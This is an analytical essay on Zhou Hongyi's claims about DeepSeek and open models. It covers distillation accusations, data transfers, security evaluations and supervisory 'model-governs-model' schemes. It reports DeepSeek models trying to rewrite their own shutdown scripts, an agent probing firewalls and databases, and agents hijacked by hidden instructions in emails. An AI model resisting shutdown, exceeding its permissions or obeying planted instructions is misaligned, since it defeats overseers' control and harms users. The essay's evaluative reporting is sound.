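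Zhou's claims about the laboratories' interests are better supported, because OpenAI has stated some of those interests openly. It had said that it could not release open models partly because Chinese firms would use them to improve their own. In January 2025 it said it was working with the US government to protect its best models from "adversaries and competitors". Two months later its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that closed models contain safeguards that prevent misuse and protect America's strategic advantage. Rao told Goldman that OpenAI was "talking out of both sides", since it described open models as dangerous while preparing to release one. *三大美国情报机构围剿中国AI* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in June 2026 and asked Washington for export controls against China because of distillation. So some American companies want their government to hold Chinese competitors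 back. But OpenAI supported the letter on open weights a month after Anthropic's request, which is hard to reconcile with a joint plan to stop open models.

A company can also gain from a warning that is true, as Zhou's own record shows. In February 2023, according to *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023), he said that ChatGPT could become self-aware and threaten humanity within two to three years. 360 sells protection against such threats. It has also received the kind of publicity that Zhou mocks in American companies. TMTPost's introduction to the October interview promotes 360's hacking system, 图龙锋, as the Chinese version of Mythos, with more than ten thousand vulnerabilities found in three months.

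### What Chinese models owe to distillation

In the same interview, Zhou said that Chinese models had improved so fast through distillation and some engineering breakthroughs. He did not name the models they had learned from. At Tsinghua, he had mentioned distillation only as a technique that DeepSeek had generously published.

The dispute over DeepSeek's use of distillation goes back to January 2025, when OpenAI accused the company of improperly building its model on ChatGPT, according to *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责* (冯, 陈 和 景, 2026). Goldman wrote that there were signs DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's o1 to start off R1's reasoning training.

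Training on OpenAI's outputs could explain only part of R1's ability. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so a competitor could mostly collect finished answers. R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics without any example answers. Text from ChatGPT could still have entered the base model's training data or the examples DeepSeek later used to make R1 a good assistant. Because DeepSeek has kept that data private, outsiders cannot check the accusation.

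In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. IT168's *模型“套娃”引发AI战* (2026) reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Nearly 200 American start-ups wrote to their government to oppose cutting off Chinese open models.

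Then, on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies. They alleged that since late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to 财新's *美国情报机构及FBI称中国6家AI公司蒸馏* (2026). The companies allegedly bought premium accounts in bulk, shared them among developers and sent requests through intermediaries to get around regional blocks. MiniMax and StepFun were also on the list, and 刘 gives these details for the other four:

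| Company | Its models | American models it allegedly used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 and V3 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, among others |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 and K3 | GPT-4o for K2, Claude Fable 5 for K3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen series | Claude 4 models and GPT-5 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not specified | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and the other two later that year, so none of the three can have helped to train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. They could have contributed only to later updates.

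China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charges had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that American firms distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures. 科工力量's *美国三大安全机构，盯上中国AI蒸馏* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia, which has openly trained models on data from Qwen3 and R1 and called R1 a "teacher model". But R1's licence permits this, and 360 relied on the same permission when it trained Light-R1. The technique may be the same, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

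Liu reasonably objects that the agencies published no evidence that outsiders can check. But the charges could still be true, and Zhou's own remark makes it hard to believe that distillation played no part.

*中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (野生编辑部, 2026), a long Chinese commentary, is more useful than either government's statement. It argues that Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking the terms of service, opening fake accounts, and silently passing users' requests to a foreign model. Only the first is about distillation itself, and it could have remained a commercial dispute. The commentary also calls the founders of Chinese AI companies politically foolish for overlooking the risk. It notes that ByteDance had learned from its troubles with TikTok and banned distillation.

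How much the practice contributed is still unclear. The American agencies called it central to the six companies' development. An Bo, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told 冯, 陈 and 景 that public evidence does not support this. He pointed to verifiable work in which Chinese developers matched American models with fewer chips, lower numerical precision and better architecture.

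The dispute matters little to a business choosing a model, because a model that is cheap and runs on the company's own servers has those advantages however its developer trained it. Zhou's larger claim, that openness produces models as good as closed ones, is harder to defend. If developers of open models keep up partly by learning from Claude and GPT, then closed laboratories are paying for some of the progress he credits to openness. This matters most for Kimi K3, which in 2026 came closer to the best closed models than R1 had and which the agencies trace to Claude Fable 5. The case that R1 succeeded on its own merits is stronger, because DeepSeek published the method behind its main advance and other laboratories have since used it.

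## What Zhou and 360 have said about DeepSeek's security

Zhou discussed American bans on DeepSeek in a video on 6 February 2025. He said the bans showed ignorance of technology, because an open model sends no data to China and does not depend on any one company or server, according to Global Times' *US' ban on DeepSeek shows ignorance of technology* (2025).

Zhou cited *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, an article by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face and its chief science officer. Wolf wrote that companies everywhere could now download DeepSeek and use it without sending data to any particular country. He was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had defended US limits on chip exports to China and described a race between the two countries. Wolf thought the idea of a race made little sense when one side had given its model to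 everyone. Wolf did not discuss the bans or DeepSeek's app.

Wolf was referring to companies that download the model and run it themselves. Zhou, at least as Global Times reported him, dropped that condition and talked about DeepSeek in general, which most users accessed through the app.

### One prompt, three routes

A model's weights cannot open a network connection by themselves. If a lawyer in Seoul in early 2025 pasted a client's contract into DeepSeek and asked for a summary, where the contract went would depend on the software and servers around the model.

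| Route | Where the contract goes | Does DeepSeek receive it? | Who supplies the safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek in China, which passed prompts on to a second Chinese company | Yes | DeepSeek |
| A foreign cloud running the weights | The cloud company's servers, in whichever country it keeps them | No | The cloud company, if it adds any |
| Private deployment | The law firm's own servers | No | The law firm, if it adds any |

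Zhou was right about private deployment and foreign clouds but wrong about the app. With a cloud, the lawyer has to trust the cloud company instead of DeepSeek, and if that company is Chinese, the contract may go to China anyway. 360's Nano AI is a service of this kind. Even private deployment can leak data if the firm connects the model to outside tools. For example, a web search sends part of the question to a search company.

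The bans mostly concerned DeepSeek's app and other services. Global Times noted that NASA and the Pentagon had banned the use of DeepSeek and that Italy's data protection authority had reportedly blocked access to it. Australia's federal government had prohibited all DeepSeek services on government systems and devices. These were reasonable precautions against sending official data to a foreign company. Zhou would have a better case against a ban that also stopped an agency from running the weights on its own isolated servers. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), similarly advises governments to base their rules on how people deploy Chinese open models.

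In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator announced that DeepSeek's app had sent users' prompts, with information about their devices and networks, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek had not obtained proper consent for this or for transfers to other companies in China and the United States, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea accuses China's DeepSeek of transferring data without consent*. DeepSeek replied that it had wanted to improve the user experience and had stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April, which means it was still sending them when Zhou recorded his video.

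The regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had passed on and to appoint a representative in South Korea, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* reports that the regulator also found users could not keep their prompts out of DeepSeek's training data until the company added an opt-out on 17 March. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

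Sending data to DeepSeek carried another risk. A week before Zhou's video, the cloud-security firm Wiz announced that anyone on the internet could open one of DeepSeek's databases without a password. The database held chat histories, internal logs and secret keys for DeepSeek's programming interface, and a visitor could take full control of it. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz's researchers found it within minutes. Neither the open database nor the Korean transfers would have affected a law firm that ran R1 on its own servers.

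### How the models behave under attack

Private deployment controls where prompts go but does not change how the model behaves. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compared the behavior of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with that of four American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its results therefore also apply to private deployment.

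One test measured agent hijacking, in which an AI agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or document it reads during a task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Another test used jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get round a model's refusal to help. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests and the American models with 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

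The announcement reported gaps too large to dismiss as spin, but it was partly political. It quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Some of the tests are also private, so outsiders cannot repeat them exactly. American models can be hijacked too. CAISI later analysed a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

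CAISI's newest evaluation devoted to a DeepSeek model appeared in May 2026 and covered ability and cost but not security. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them non-public so that developers were unlikely to have trained on them. It then scored models like students sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is:

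p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rated the models' abilities on a scale where V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That gap means GPT-5.5 has roughly 13 times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested a gap of about two months. On a set of hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 71%, which makes V4 Pro less useful to both security companies and criminals.

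In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again included security tests, with DeepSeek V4 as a comparison. GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, resisted hijacking better than the other open models, and none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on it worked. So R1's weakness probably had more to do with DeepSeek's training than with openness. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than the American models, and the other Chinese models answered them even more often.

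Chinese testers have also found problems. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, found in November that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safety filters and 12% with them. Those filters run on the provider's servers and do not come with the weights. A company that deploys DeepSeek privately keeps its prompts to itself but has to build or buy its own filters.

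### The attacks of January 2025

On 27 January, days after R1's release, DeepSeek announced "large-scale malicious attacks" on its online service and limited new registrations. The company did not say what form the attacks took, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025).

360 was one of several Chinese security companies that filled in the details. Its experts told 郭媛丹 and 马俊 (2025), in *DeepSeek遭网攻*, that these were mainly distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a server with traffic until ordinary users cannot get through. They described three phases:

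- **Until 27 January:** The attacks were fairly mild. From 20 January they included "reflection", in which an attacker sends small requests to public servers in the victim's name and the servers send much larger replies to the victim.
- **From midday on 27 January:** Large numbers of requests arrived through proxies, which made them harder to block. DeepSeek switched to a new internet address early the next morning.
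- **From the early hours of 30 January:** Two botnets, RapperBot and HailBot, joined in. These are networks of hijacked devices whose operators sell attacks. DeepSeek added another address.

Zhou's former partner Qi Xiangdong heads a different company, QiAnXin, whose laboratory XLab dated the first attacks to 3 or 4 January, more than two weeks before R1's release. XLab agreed that the attacks had escalated on 27 and 28 January. It also recorded many attempts to guess passwords, all from American internet addresses, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). Half of those addresses were exits from VPNs, which hide a user's location, so the attackers could have been anywhere. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) reported that a third company, NSFocus, logged waves of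 DDoS attacks on 25, 26 and 27 January.

None of this identifies the attackers. 360's experts warned of "state-level" opponents because the attacks were so large and well organised. But anyone with money can hire a botnet, so the use of one is not evidence that a government was involved. 360 sells threat detection services, and its experts also argued that AI companies needed to get better at detecting threats.

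On 28 January Zhou offered DeepSeek free comprehensive protection. *360宣布无偿为DeepSeek提供安全服务* (古, 2025) reports that 360 used the same announcement to promote a "DeepSeek high-speed line", with its own attack-resistant server room, in its Nano AI search. The article mentions no reply from DeepSeek. The offer may have been sincere, but 360 was also inviting DeepSeek's frustrated users to try its own product.

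The attacks support another argument in Wolf's article that Zhou could have used. Wolf argued that open models make AI more resilient, because many providers can run the same model and an outage at one does not stop the others. A flood of traffic to DeepSeek's servers does not affect a company that runs R1 on its own servers.

### Model-governs-model

According to Profit, Zhou said at the CPPCC session in March 2025 that the risks of open models include hallucination (making up false information), manipulation by attackers and unauthorised access to information. He also saw hallucination as a sign of creativity, and said it could be reduced by checking answers against the internet, a company's own documents or other models. Despite these risks, he argued that "not developing AI is the greatest insecurity".

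At a forum in Tianjin that May, Zhou said the danger grows when companies give models tools. An agent that hallucinates or is controlled by an attacker might send an important email to the wrong person or stop a production line, according to 环球网's *2025上合组织论坛* (2025). In February, 360's experts had also warned of poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. Both risks are awkward for Zhou, who told his Tsinghua audience that governments and companies were deploying DeepSeek privately because it was transparent and trustworthy. Users cannot check DeepSeek's private training data for poisoning, and nobody can reliably find a backdoor by looking at billions of weights.

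His remedy is "model-governs-model" (以模制模), in which security models supervise the base model. Zhou has described what they should do but not an exact procedure. For a law firm's assistant that can read email and search the firm's files, it might work like this:

1. A security model reads the lawyer's request and any emails the assistant is about to process, looking for hidden instructions.
2. When the assistant asks for a file, a security model checks whether this lawyer is allowed to see it.
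3. When the assistant tries to use a tool, for instance to send an email, a security model checks that the action belongs to the task and blocks it if not.
4. Before the lawyer sees the answer, another model compares it with the firm's documents or reliable websites.

By October 2026 Zhou was describing the supervisors as guards that could watch a company's thousands of agents, stop them and close the isolated environment they run in. He told TMTPost that only other AI systems could fight an AI that had escaped control. His example of the danger was OpenClaw, an agent program that may download any software and use any tool to finish a task. Inside a company network, he said, it had probed firewalls and tried to manipulate databases. He called it worse than a virus and said 360 had therefore rejected OpenClaw's design for its own agent product, Nano Work.

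There is some evidence that the general idea works. In Concordia AI's test, the provider's filters cut attempts to rewrite the shutdown script by more than two thirds. There is much less evidence for 360's version. The company says its security model draws on 30 billion yuan of investment over ten years and 20 years of security data, but neither figure measures how many attacks the model stops. Its hacking system has found many software vulnerabilities, but that is a different task from supervising an agent.

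The supervising model can also be fooled. If an assistant obeys 10% of hidden instructions and its supervisor misses 10% of those cases, only 1% of the instructions get through, provided the two fail independently. They may not, because wording that deceives one language model often deceives another, especially if both come from the same base model. Some decisions don't need AI. An ordinary permission system can control who may open a file, and the wording of an email can't affect its decision. A sensible company would use fixed rules where it can and a supervising model for judgements that rules can't cover, such as whether an email fits the task.

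360 has an obvious interest here, since it gains potential customers as more companies deploy DeepSeek without its maker's filters. 古 reported that at Tsinghua, Zhou listed AI security among the six areas where he expected DeepSeek to create new business, and offered model-governs-model as the answer to problems that widespread use of DeepSeek would cause.

### Misuse of open weights

A security model protects the company that installs it but does not stop someone from downloading an open model to attack others. Zhou told TMTPost that this is why Americans fear open models and compare them to the spread of nuclear weapons, since even a petty criminal with a hacking AI could launch an attack. He replied that misuse is not the AI's fault and can be isolated, but did not explain how.

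This is one of his weaker answers, and his own warnings count against it. In the same interview he said that first-rate human hackers are rare, but that anyone with a fairly good AI hacker can make a thousand copies that never sleep. Open weights make this copying easier because no developer is there to notice it or cut off access.

Zhou has better grounds for distrusting the nuclear comparison. 苏若林 and 贾开 (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue that it hides basic differences between the technologies and pushes people towards Cold War thinking. Most uses of an open model are harmless, unlike those of a warhead. But the comparison also understates how easily models can spread, since copying a file is far easier than making a bomb. The fear of misuse exists in China as well as America. A Tsinghua University report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), treats the misuse of advanced AI by terrorists and criminal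 gangs as a serious threat to international security.

The main objection to Zhou is that nobody can recall released weights. The developer of a closed model can ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model, but copies of open weights stay in circulation. CAISI notes that users can remove an open model's trained refusals. DeepSeek itself acknowledged in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026 that its control weakens once weights are released, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (刘晓洁, 2026). Under the policy, DeepSeek will approve online services and open weights separately, and will turn off its server filters when testing any model it plans to open.

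The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek will compare a new model with those already available:

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Extra risk analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
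| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and evidence of a safe margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

The comparison makes sense, because a model weaker than one already available gives criminals little they didn't already have. But each time a rival releases a stronger open model, DeepSeek can release more under the L1 rules, even if the absolute danger has grown. The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis for the strongest models, ChinaTechNews reported.

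Open weights also help defenders, as DeepSeek argues in the policy. For instance, a Chinese model helped investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. It is still unclear whether defenders or attackers gain more, and the answer may change as models improve.

If DeepSeek decides that a future model is too dangerous to release openly, it could still offer the model through its own service. Users would then have to send their prompts to DeepSeek, so Zhou's reply to the bans would not apply to that model.
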